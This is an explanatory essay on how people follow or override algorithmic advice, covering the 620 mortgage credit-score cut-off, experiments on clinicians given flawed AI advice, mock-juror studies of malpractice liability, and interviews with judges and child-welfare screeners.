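In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders describing three levels of review based on credit scores. Above 660, a basic review was enough. Between 620 and 660, the lender had to examine the applicant's whole credit history. Below 620, it had to be especially thorough and, unless there were extenuating circumstances, treat the score as a strong sign that the applicant wasn't willing enough to repay. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, quote this letter and similar guidance that Fannie Mae issued in 1997. Fannie Mae had found that the very small group of borrowers with scores of 620 or less accounted for about half of eventual defaults. Even so, it told lenders that it set no minimum score and that their staff should use good judgment below 620.

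The score was a prediction, and the two buyers had a rule that used it to set how carefully to check an applicant. In July 1997 Freddie Mac sent out a memo warning against relying on the score alone, which suggests that some lenders were using it to decide whom to refuse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Qualifying for Loan Could Get Bit Easier*, the memo explained that someone with a score of 610 might be acceptable and someone with 630 might be a bad risk. Even a homeowner with 585 could qualify to refinance if she had, say, 30 percent equity in the home.

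Lenders who sold loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac were bound by contract to follow the guidance, including the required checks. A lender who didn't could be sued, have to buy loans back or lose the buyer altogether. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* concluded that lenders had no real alternative to using scores, since Freddie Mac was already using them to check the quality of loans. Each buyer also had a reason to copy the other. Bubb and Kaufman cite an account in which Fannie Mae adopted Freddie Mac's cut-offs after receiving many loans that Freddie Mac had rejected.

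Software then built the 620 cut-off into lenders' daily work. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector took an applicant's score, debts, income and deposit and returned a recommendation. American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* reported that Freddie Mac expected its program to soon handle half of the loans it bought. The programs calculated risk on a smooth scale but also contained special rules for scores below 620. An applicant with 620 was therefore noticeably more likely to get "approve" than a similar applicant with 619. Lenders used the programs even for loans they planned to keep or to sell to other investors.

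Neither program could return "reject". If an application came back as "refer", a loan officer could still approve it, but only after collecting more evidence of income and savings, asking about past problems and perhaps interviewing the applicant. If it came back as "approve", the officer usually had nothing left to decide. Loan officers therefore kept full discretion only over the applications that took the most work.

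### Comparing borrowers on either side of 620

Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, and the number of Americans at each score changes smoothly. If lenders paid no special attention to 620, the number of loans should also change smoothly there, and defaults should fall slightly as scores rise. To test this, researchers use a regression discontinuity design, in which they fit one curve to the data below 620 and another to the data above it, then measure the gap between the curves at 620. Albright's comparison of Kentucky defendants with 13 and 14 points uses the same idea.

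The comparison would be misleading if weaker applicants could easily raise their scores above the cut-off. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, says that improving a score takes three to six months. Some applicants may still wait that long, since Bubb and Kaufman found unusually many government-insured loans at exactly 620 and 660.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) used the 620 credit score cut-off to study securitization, in which a company bundles loans together and sells investors a share of the repayments. Their data covered more than a million subprime home loans (made to riskier borrowers at higher rates) from 2001 to 2006, all of which were sold to investors. They focused on "low-documentation" loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income. On average, there were about twice as many of these loans just above 620 as just below it, and those above were 10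 to 25 percent more likely to be in default, despite their slightly better scores. Interest rates and deposits were about the same on both sides of the cut-off.

Keys and colleagues conclude that lenders checked applicants less carefully above the cut-off because they expected to sell those loans more easily. Investors saw the score but not what a loan officer might learn by asking how secure someone's job was, so a lender who planned to sell had little reason to ask. For loans with full proof of income, the jump in the number of loans came at a score of 600 instead, and defaults didn't rise there. This fits the explanation because a lender who has an applicant's pay records has less left to find out.

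### The dispute over why lenders changed their behavior at 620

Bubb and Kaufman (2014) agree that lenders checked less carefully above 620 but reject this explanation. They argue that lenders were following guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which was written for lenders, not investors.

They use a simple model to show why a sensible lender might use such a cut-off even if it kept every loan. Suppose a lender makes loans of $100,000 and loses the full amount when a borrower defaults. A thorough check costs $1,000 in staff time and detects one future defaulter in four. Checking 100 applicants with a 4 percent risk of default would cost $100,000 and prevent one default, which would save $100,000. The check breaks even at that level of risk, so it is worthwhile for riskier applicants but not for safer ones. Just below the cut-off, where the lender checks applicants, it would refuse one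 in 100, and 3 of the other 99 would default. Just above it, the lender would approve all 100 without a check, and 4 would default. The default rate would be higher above the cut-off because the lender had reasonably saved money on checks, not because it was careless about loans that somebody else would own.

The two explanations differ on whether lenders were more likely to sell a loan if the borrower's score was just above 620. Keys and colleagues couldn't measure this directly, because their main data contained only loans that lenders had sold. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans at a score of 619 and sells 90 of them, and makes 200 at 620 and sells 180. The number of sold loans doubles, but the lender sells 90 percent of its loans at both scores, so it has no extra reason to be careless at 620.

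Bubb and Kaufman used records that included both sold and unsold loans. The table gives their results for loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. They counted a borrower as defaulting if she fell at least two months behind within three years.

| Score | Default rate just below the line | Change in default rate at the line | Change in share of loans sold |
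|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 23.2% | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| 660 | 15.3% | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |

The number of loans also jumped at both scores, but the share that lenders sold hardly changed. Among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, 1,530 went to borrowers with a score of 619 and 3,238 to borrowers with a score of 620. The share of these loans that lenders sold rose from 81 percent to about 83 percent at 620.

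Keys and colleagues replied that these figures mixed two separate markets, and that only private investors used the 620 cut-off, for low-documentation loans alone. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18 percent of the smaller loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They added that requiring less proof of income is itself a form of looser screening, so studying only low-documentation loans biases the comparison. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data that included loans banks had kept and still found that securitization affected how subprime lenders screened low-documentation borrowers. They attributed this partly to how quickly lenders could sell a loan, although Bubb and Kaufman found only small differences in speed at the cut-offs.

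Both sides also cite the laws against predatory lending that Georgia and New Jersey passed and soon weakened. Investors became reluctant to buy loans from these states, and the jump in the number of subprime loans at 620 shrank by about 95 percent while the laws were in full force. This suggests that lenders were responding to what they could sell. But the laws also restricted risky lending directly, which alone could have shrunk the jump, and Bubb and Kaufman found that the share of loans sold didn't fall in either state. Defaults in these states were also about equal on both sides of 620 when the laws were not in force, which is when Keys and colleagues' theory predicts a gap.

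The best evidence for Bubb and Kaufman's explanation comes from 2008 and 2009, when private investors had almost stopped buying mortgages. If those investors had created the 620 cut-off, it should have weakened, but the jump in lending at that score was largest in 2009 and 2010. Some of this may reflect formal rules, since Fannie Mae began to set a minimum score in 2008. However, the cut-off also appeared among government-insured loans, nearly all of which lenders could sell at any score. Securitization may have made lenders less careful during the boom, but it doesn't explain why they kept using 620 afterward.

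According to Keys and colleagues, lenders followed the 620 cut-off because of what they expected investors to buy, and would have moved it if investors' preferences had changed. Bubb and Kaufman's explanation is that lenders' contracts required different checks above and below 620, and their software applied those checks automatically. Under either explanation, loan officers could follow the cut-off without believing that it marked a real difference between borrowers.

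### The borrowers below the line

Neither explanation fully accounts for how many loans were missing below 620. Suppose the number of loans in the table doubled at 620, as it did for the larger loans. For every 100 loans just below 620, of which about 23 defaulted, there would be 200 just above it, of which about 53 defaulted. The extra 100 loans would include about 30 defaults, and the other 70 borrowers would have kept up with their payments. Checks that detected only future defaulters would not have excluded those 70.

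Some of them may have borrowed elsewhere or waited for their scores to rise. Others may have given up when a lender asked for more documents, or met a lender that didn't think a small loan was worth the work. Many of these people would not appear in a record of overrides, because no loan officer decided their cases. Freddie Mac seems to have seen this danger, since the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* includes Freddie Mac's advice that lenders should not reject people in a quick screening before they apply.

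Doing fewer checks on applicants who score above the cut-off could also make the score less reliable. In a 2004 email, quoted in testimony published by the House Oversight Democrats, a Freddie Mac employee suggested that FICO scores might predict mortgage defaults well partly because of "all the other processes traditionally required in mortgages". If lenders dropped those processes because they trusted the score, they could no longer safely assume it would stay as accurate as it had been.

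### Minimum scores and new scoring models in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, Fannie Mae had a formal minimum score of 620 for loans submitted through Desktop Underwriter. It removed this minimum for new applications from 16 November 2025, several years after Freddie Mac made a similar change. Desktop Underwriter's own risk assessment replaced the minimum, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* (2025), so the decision didn't return to loan officers. Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, said "Our underwriting standards are the same", according to Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* (2025).

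Lenders and companies that buy loans from smaller lenders may still set their own minimums. According to its *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates* (2025), Pennymac, one such buyer, dropped the minimum for standard Fannie Mae loans but kept 620 for a refinancing program called RefiNow. It also required at least one borrower on each loan to have a score. *Fannie Mae Scraps 620 Minimum Credit Score. Will More Applicants Be Approved?* (2025) predicted that most borrowers would still need 620 or more because the software gives the score so much weight. The 620 cut-off can therefore outlast the official minimum, though one company's rules and a forecast don't show how many lenders kept it.

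Lenders can now also choose between scoring models. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting VantageScore 4.0, a rival to FICO, from about 50 lenders in May 2026, and Pulte opened it to all lenders on 3 September. It uses changes in a person's debts over time and can score some people whose credit history is too short for the older FICO model. The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender* (2026) gives the example of someone who scores 612 on FICO and 628 on VantageScore. With the same finances, she would fall below a lender's minimum of 620 on FICO but above it on VantageScore. Lenders do not have to adopt the new model. Sinnock's *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (2026) reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still not accepting FICO 10T, a newer FICO model, at the end of September 2026.

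The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans against default, will accept both new models from January 2027. Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027* (2026) explains that borrowers will still need a score of at least 500, or 580 for the smallest deposit, and that people who score below 620 and have high debts relative to their income will still get a manual review. If a lender submits scores from several models, the lowest counts, and the FHA's software will approve the application automatically only if every model leads to "accept". A lender that wants to avoid manual reviews therefore has a reason to submit a score from only one model.

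### Pressure from buyers

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no direct control over loan officers, whereas Kentucky's legislature addressed its recommendation to judges and ICE's supervisors could reverse an officer's decision. The two companies contracted with lenders, and a loan officer mostly encountered their guidance through her employer's policies and a result on a screen. She could approve an applicant with a credit score of 610 without disobeying anyone, but her employer might then have to defend the file to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac or buy the loan back. If a borrower with a score of 640 defaulted, the lender could show that it had made the required checks.

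This makes it hard to say whose authority, if anyone's, was behind a refusal at a score of 619. Fannie Mae claimed that lenders had to follow its rules about checks, but in the 1990s it openly said they could lend below 620. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a credit score can count as a decision when lenders rely on it heavily, but the American cut-off depended on several companies whose rules each left the final decision to someone else. Removing one company's minimum may change little for a loan officer whose employer, software or loan buyer still uses the old number.

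## Controlled experiments on clinicians, lay decision-makers and mock jurors

Experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice that they are free to reject, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. They either use cases with known answers or insert the errors themselves. By contrast, when a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with a credit score of 619, neither the lender nor a researcher studying the refusal learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Other researchers have examined the fear of liability by asking members of the public to act as jurors and judge doctors who rejected an algorithm's advice.

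### Wrong advice about mammograms and heart sounds

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories, with a suggested category beside each image. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

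Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The figure fell from 81 to 25 percent for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent for very experienced ones. These drops include any gain from good suggestions as well as the harm from bad ones. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would rate 60 percent correctly without advice, bad suggestions would lower her accuracy by 40 points, and the other 20 points of the gap would come from good suggestions.

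The more recent *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested whether doctors notice that a tool is getting worse. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally 0. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only 12.5 percent mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

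Neely concludes that the physicians did not reliably override the AI. However, all the AI's advice in the last stage was wrong, so every correct answer meant rejecting it. The physicians therefore rejected it at least 58 percent of the time, even though most of them didn't report that the AI had deteriorated. The AI may not have caused all the remaining mistakes, because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in that stage, which may have made the cases harder to judge even without advice.

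### Wrong advice from language models

Training doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. As in the mammogram study, part of that difference comes from not having good advice on those cases.

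In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having 46 physicians in dermatology answer each of 16 questions alone before they saw any advice. The advice came from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. After seeing it, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

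This design also allows the influence rate to be calculated separately for good and bad advice. In 171 cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physician switched to CORA's answer in 110 of them, or 64 percent. In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 17, or 35 percent. Overall, physicians yielded in 127 of 219 disagreements, an influence rate of 58 percent. They yielded to good advice nearly twice as often as to bad, although the overall rate might look like heavy deference in a hospital's records.

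Physicians were much more likely to give up a correct answer when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one citation supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The researchers didn't randomly assign convincing citations, so the difference may arise partly because some wrong answers were more plausible, making physicians more likely both to accept the citation and to change their minds. A physician who changes her answer because a source seems to support the advice is treating the advice as evidence rather than obeying it.

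Pathologists gave up correct judgments less often in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which they estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. The threshold that mattered was 25 percent. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support (about 7 percent), they moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side after seeing the AI's estimate. In another 29, they moved from the wrong side to the correct one. The 7 percent understates the effect of wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include ones in which the AI was right.

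Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, although it seemed to make the experts' errors larger. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people defer to advice for lack of time, because the experts made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, and an overloaded official may skip that step.

### Forming one's own view first

One popular remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice, so that they have their own judgment to compare with it. Psychologists call this kind of technique cognitive forcing. It didn't help in the heart-sounds experiment. According to Neely, physicians who formed a view first were right 52 percent of the time in the final stage, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The experiment included only 48 physicians, so that difference could be due to chance.

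In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to use a customized version of GPT-4 either from the start of each case or only after answering alone. The first group scored 85 percent and the second 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second group had scored 75 before seeing the AI's response. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who used the AI from the start did about 9 points better.

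The AI alone scored 87 percent, however, so physicians who followed it closely would usually have done well. The trial shows that forming a view first has little benefit when advice is good, but the remedy is meant for bad advice. Physicians who used the AI for a second opinion pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that its supposedly independent analysis drew on those answers. The AI might therefore have confirmed some physicians' mistakes.

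The evidence for the remedy is better among lay people. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which they estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's and then had a chance to revise. Their first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36 percent of cases, but in about a third of those they became less accurate after seeing it.

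Noti and Chen trained a program to show the algorithm's prediction only when it was likely to help. They tested it on 1,096 people, who all made their own prediction first. People predicted slightly more accurately with this selective advice than with constant advice. They accepted the advice about 31 percent of the time when they always saw it, 74 percent when the program chose when to show it, and 68 percent when it appeared at random. The random advice was no better than the constant advice, so people seem to have trusted it more because they saw it less often. If an organization withholds some recommendations to give staff more freedom, staff could defer more to the ones that remain.

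Another remedy is to tell people which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports an experiment in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberately flawed recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But a green light beside a wrong recommendation might make physicians less likely to reject it.

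### Whether a risk score changes the weight people give to risk

All these experiments had a correct answer. A decision about bail or a loan also depends on how much risk is acceptable. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether a risk score also changes how much risk people accept. Suppose people think a defendant has a 40 percent risk of misconduct, whether or not they see a score. If 30 percent of them would detain him without the score and 35 percent with it, the score has made them less willing to accept the same risk.

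Green and Chen recruited people online, 2,140 of whom passed their checks. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the others considered applicants for government home improvement loans. In each setting, half of the participants saw a numerical risk score with no recommendation. Three-quarters made decisions, and the rest only estimated risk. The researchers kept these tasks separate because estimating a risk makes people think about it more, which could hide the score's effect. They used the estimators' average estimate of risk for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed.

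The scores made people's risk estimates more accurate, but they also changed how people weighed risk when making decisions. In the bail setting, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk. In the loan setting, they became more cautious at every level of risk. Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if the scores had only improved the estimates. Compared with that simulation, the change in how people weighed risk increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent and reduced government aid by 8.3 percent.

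A tool that only makes predictions can therefore shift the threshold people apply to its predictions, even though nobody has recommended a new one. That would change policy without a legislative vote, unlike Kentucky's recommendation to release, which the legislature had voted for. The participants were lay people with nothing at stake in their decisions, and a judge with a settled view of acceptable risk might be harder to influence.

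### What short tasks leave out

Nobody in these experiments could be sued or reprimanded, so fear of either can't explain why people followed bad advice. Removing the penalties for overriding a tool would therefore probably not stop this kind of mistake. The experiments can't show how much more often people would follow advice if their careers were at risk.

Experimental conditions also differ from those at work in ways that could make people look either better or worse. Everett and colleagues' physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case, while Kentucky's judges decided bail in a few minutes. But a radiologist in a hospital may have months to learn which images the software gets wrong, and colleagues who warn her about them. Researchers also made the advice wrong unusually often, in 12 of 40 mammograms and half of the written cases. A tool that is wrong once in a hundred cases does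 less damage, but its users get less practice at noticing its errors.

Neely doubts that a credit officer or claims assessor who approves an AI's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. Neely may be right about someone who approves most files unread, but Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners often disregarded wrong scores in their ordinary work.

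### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject treatment advice

Most malpractice claims settle, so it is hard to learn from court records whether rejecting an algorithm's advice makes a doctor more likely to lose. Researchers instead describe a fictional lawsuit to members of the public. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults and analyzed answers from 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected this advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision,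 with higher ratings implying less liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no lay juries in malpractice cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows each group's average ratings and the years it took part.

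| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

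Every group rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it. In 2020 the gap was 1.9 points, or 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect. But this gap reflects both disagreement with the AI and the choice of an unusual treatment, because a doctor who rejects the standard dose does both. Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment isolates the penalty for disagreeing. Among US adults in 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had recommended the high dose, a difference of 1.22 points. By 2023 the difference was 0.42.

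The later figures suggest that the incentive to accept AI advice has shrunk, although the two surveys worded the question slightly differently. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as such tools became common. The ratings also don't support some legal scholars' expectation that doctors would be safest giving standard care whatever the AI recommended. In 2020, participants judged a doctor who accepted the high dose slightly more favorably than one who rejected it, and in the later study each group rated the two about equally.

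Participants also judged with hindsight, knowing that the fictional doctor had either rejected advice that was right for the patient or accepted advice that was wrong. Since every scenario included an AI, the ratings can't show whether agreeing with it protects a doctor or disagreeing with it hurts him.

### Radiologists who miss what an AI flagged

In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and was being sued. The experiment included a group with no AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants in each condition who sided against the radiologist.

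| What participants read | Brain bleed (652 people) | Cancer (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants clearly penalized the radiologist for rejecting advice. When the AI flagged an abnormality, the share who sided against the radiologist rose by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. There was little sign of the protection from blame that Albright's model gives people who follow advice. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, participants were hardly more forgiving than when there was no AI, unless they also learned how rarely the AI missed anything.

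Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case and reduced it in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right and sympathize more with radiologists once they know it isn't.

In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 percent found against him if he had looked at the scan only once, after the flag. If he had also read it before seeing the AI's result, 53 percent did, close to the 56 percent who found against a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment. Forming a view first did little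 to improve doctors' accuracy in the experiments above, but it may help them in court. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a second reading would also help when the AI had missed the problem.

### Whether the fear of liability is well founded

The fear is reasonable when a radiologist is deciding whether to dismiss a flag. If she dismisses it and is wrong, the flag will probably count against her, whereas an unnecessary scan is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". He added that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests. But the fear gives her no reason to defer when the AI finds nothing, because she is safer reporting a bleed that it missed.

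Treatment advice is different because both accepting and rejecting it can harm the patient. Suppose harmed patients win 30 percent of cases against doctors who followed bad advice and 60 percent against doctors who rejected good advice. Suppose also that a doctor is 60 percent sure a recommendation is wrong, and that either mistake would lead to a lawsuit. Her chance of losing a case is 18 percent if she follows the advice (60 percent of 30) and 24 percent if she rejects it (40 percent of 60), so she is legally safer following advice she thinks is probably wrong. If she were 80 percent sure, the figures would be 24 and 12 percent, and rejecting it would be safer. As in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the legal pressure to follow the advice matters only when she is fairly unsure.

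Percentages from mock-juror experiments can't be applied directly to real trials, because mock jurors read a short account alone, whereas actual jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. Ratings of reasonableness don't translate directly into verdicts either. In the 2023 survey, even the US doctor who rejected standard advice was rated above the middle of the scale. Still, few doctors would want to risk a claim. Payments in radiology claims averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, and settlements also depend partly on what each side expects a jury to do.

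A hospital can change some of those odds by measuring how often its software's flags are false and giving radiologists the figure. A radiologist who dismisses a flag can then show a jury that figure in addition to giving her own account.

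## Interviews and fieldwork with judges, caseworkers and nurses

To learn why a judge or caseworker followed an algorithm's score, researchers have to interview them or watch them work. Records of decisions don't include motives, and experiments with mock jurors can show whether a doctor has good reason to fear rejecting an algorithm's advice, but not whether that fear makes doctors follow it. Most interview and observation studies cover only a dozen or two people, so they are much better at identifying people's reasons than at measuring how common each reason is.

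### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania has had a risk tool for sentencing since July 2020. It adds up points for factors such as age, gender and earlier convictions, and the total, from 0 to 18, estimates how likely someone is to have a new conviction within three years of leaving prison. Judges never see the total. If it is low or high, a small box on the sentencing form contains the words "Additional Information", and otherwise it contains "NA". The label is a recommendation to find out more about the defendant, usually by ordering a background report from the probation department. The report might help the judge identify people who don't need to go to prison.

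For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 judges from five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state commission that developed the tool. Only two judges regularly consulted it, and neither could recall a case where it had affected whether they ordered a report. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless". Several asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form, and one did not believe that the county used such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

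Distrust of algorithms seems to be only part of the reason that few of the judges Pruss interviewed used the risk tool regularly. About half worried that it ignored the defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But distrust mostly came up later in the interviews, when Pruss asked about other concerns, and many of the judges wanted more data at sentencing. Even among four vocal supporters of other risk tools, only one claimed to consult this one regularly.

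Pruss blames the organization instead. Judges already had settled habits for ordering background reports (some did so in every trial case, others almost never), and nearly half didn't find the reports useful. After years of public opposition, the commission had removed the scores from the form, which left judges with a label that contained very little information. The pandemic then disrupted the campaign to inform judges about the tool. One judge gave Pruss an interview while a virtual training session ran in the background on the same computer, so training may not have helped much anyway.

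The theories of compliance described earlier would also predict this result, because none of the usual pressures applied. Pruss found no sign that managers were using the tool to monitor judges. Following its advice meant ordering a report that could take 60 days or more, while a defendant facing a minor sentence might be waiting in jail. Ignoring the advice was quicker, as it is with the medication alerts that doctors dismiss. The label "Additional Information" also gave judges little protection from criticism, since it would be a weak defense of a lenient sentence.

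Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part. She thinks they probably knew more about risk tools than most judges, which would strengthen her finding. Some who declined said they knew nothing about the tool. The commission's figures also showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

### Scores as a shortcut and an excuse

Judges in pretrial hearings seem to use scores much more. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The hearings typically last about five minutes. The judge starts with only a police report, then hears a score and brief arguments from whichever lawyers are there.

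One judge, whom Esthappan calls Brown, said that when a score was high, he looked for the reason to see whether he agreed with the recommendation. But when he had just rushed into court and hadn't prepared, he opened the file and went straight to the score. So the same judge may weigh the score as evidence in some cases but rely on it instead of reading the evidence when he is unprepared.

Judges also disregarded scores, mostly when the charge seemed either more serious or less serious than the score implied. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, Garcia interrupted a public defender who was citing a low score, and ordered detention because the defendant's gun had an extra-large magazine.

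Several judges feared publicity. Judges in two of the counties stood for reelection, and those in one had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision today that could put them in the paper tomorrow. Judge Hall admitted that when a victim wanted someone locked up, he sometimes cited the score to justify setting a bond instead. In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. Judges who departed from a score said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief reason.

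Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions, and that a judge who is harsher than the score recommends faces no political consequences. Judge Hall, however, used the score to defend leniency, as Albright's model would predict. Esthappan didn't systematically match the interviews to outcomes, so it is hard to say which use is more common. If a judge decides first and mentions the score only because it agrees with the decision, the advice isn't binding, however often the judge cites it.

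In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 63 percent of judges said they often or always agreed with pretrial scores, and 79 percent said they often or always decided in line with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 percent often decided in line with the recommendations without often agreeing with the scores. This is only a rough sign that advice binds some judges, because a judge can doubt a score and still find the recommendation sensible. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021) followed the survey with interviews for *The Intuitive-Override Model*. According to Esthappan, those judges valued the scores but had doubts about their accuracy, and decided case by case how to use them.

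### Quiet resistance

Staff who think managers are using a tool to watch them may resist it without openly rejecting its advice. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court, where police officers and legal professionals feared that predictive software would limit their discretion and help managers monitor their performance. Pruss describes two of their responses as foot-dragging and "data obfuscation", or manipulating a system's data until its output is useless. Resistance was strongest where a tool had also come to be used to track productivity.

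Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools push discretion into less visible parts of an organization. Pruss found some support for this in Pennsylvania, where probation officers had enormous freedom in preparing the more detailed risk assessments that some counties use. In one county, their reports recommended a sentence. A record of how often judges followed a risk score would miss any earlier influence probation officers had on the case.

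### Call screeners who thought someone was counting

In Allegheny County, monitoring seems to have made child-welfare staff more compliant, at least outwardly. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors and watched eleven of them at work.

Staff knew that an internal analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode "mandatory" flags. They didn't know whether the team had an acceptable number in mind, but in some months they felt they had overridden too many. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgment. One supervisor described screeners who saw no safety concern in a flagged report but asked whether they had to send it for investigation anyway. The supervisor helped them work through it because "you don't want to be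 accused of not using the tool". What staff believed about the analytics team was enough to change decisions, though the interviews don't show what the team would have done.

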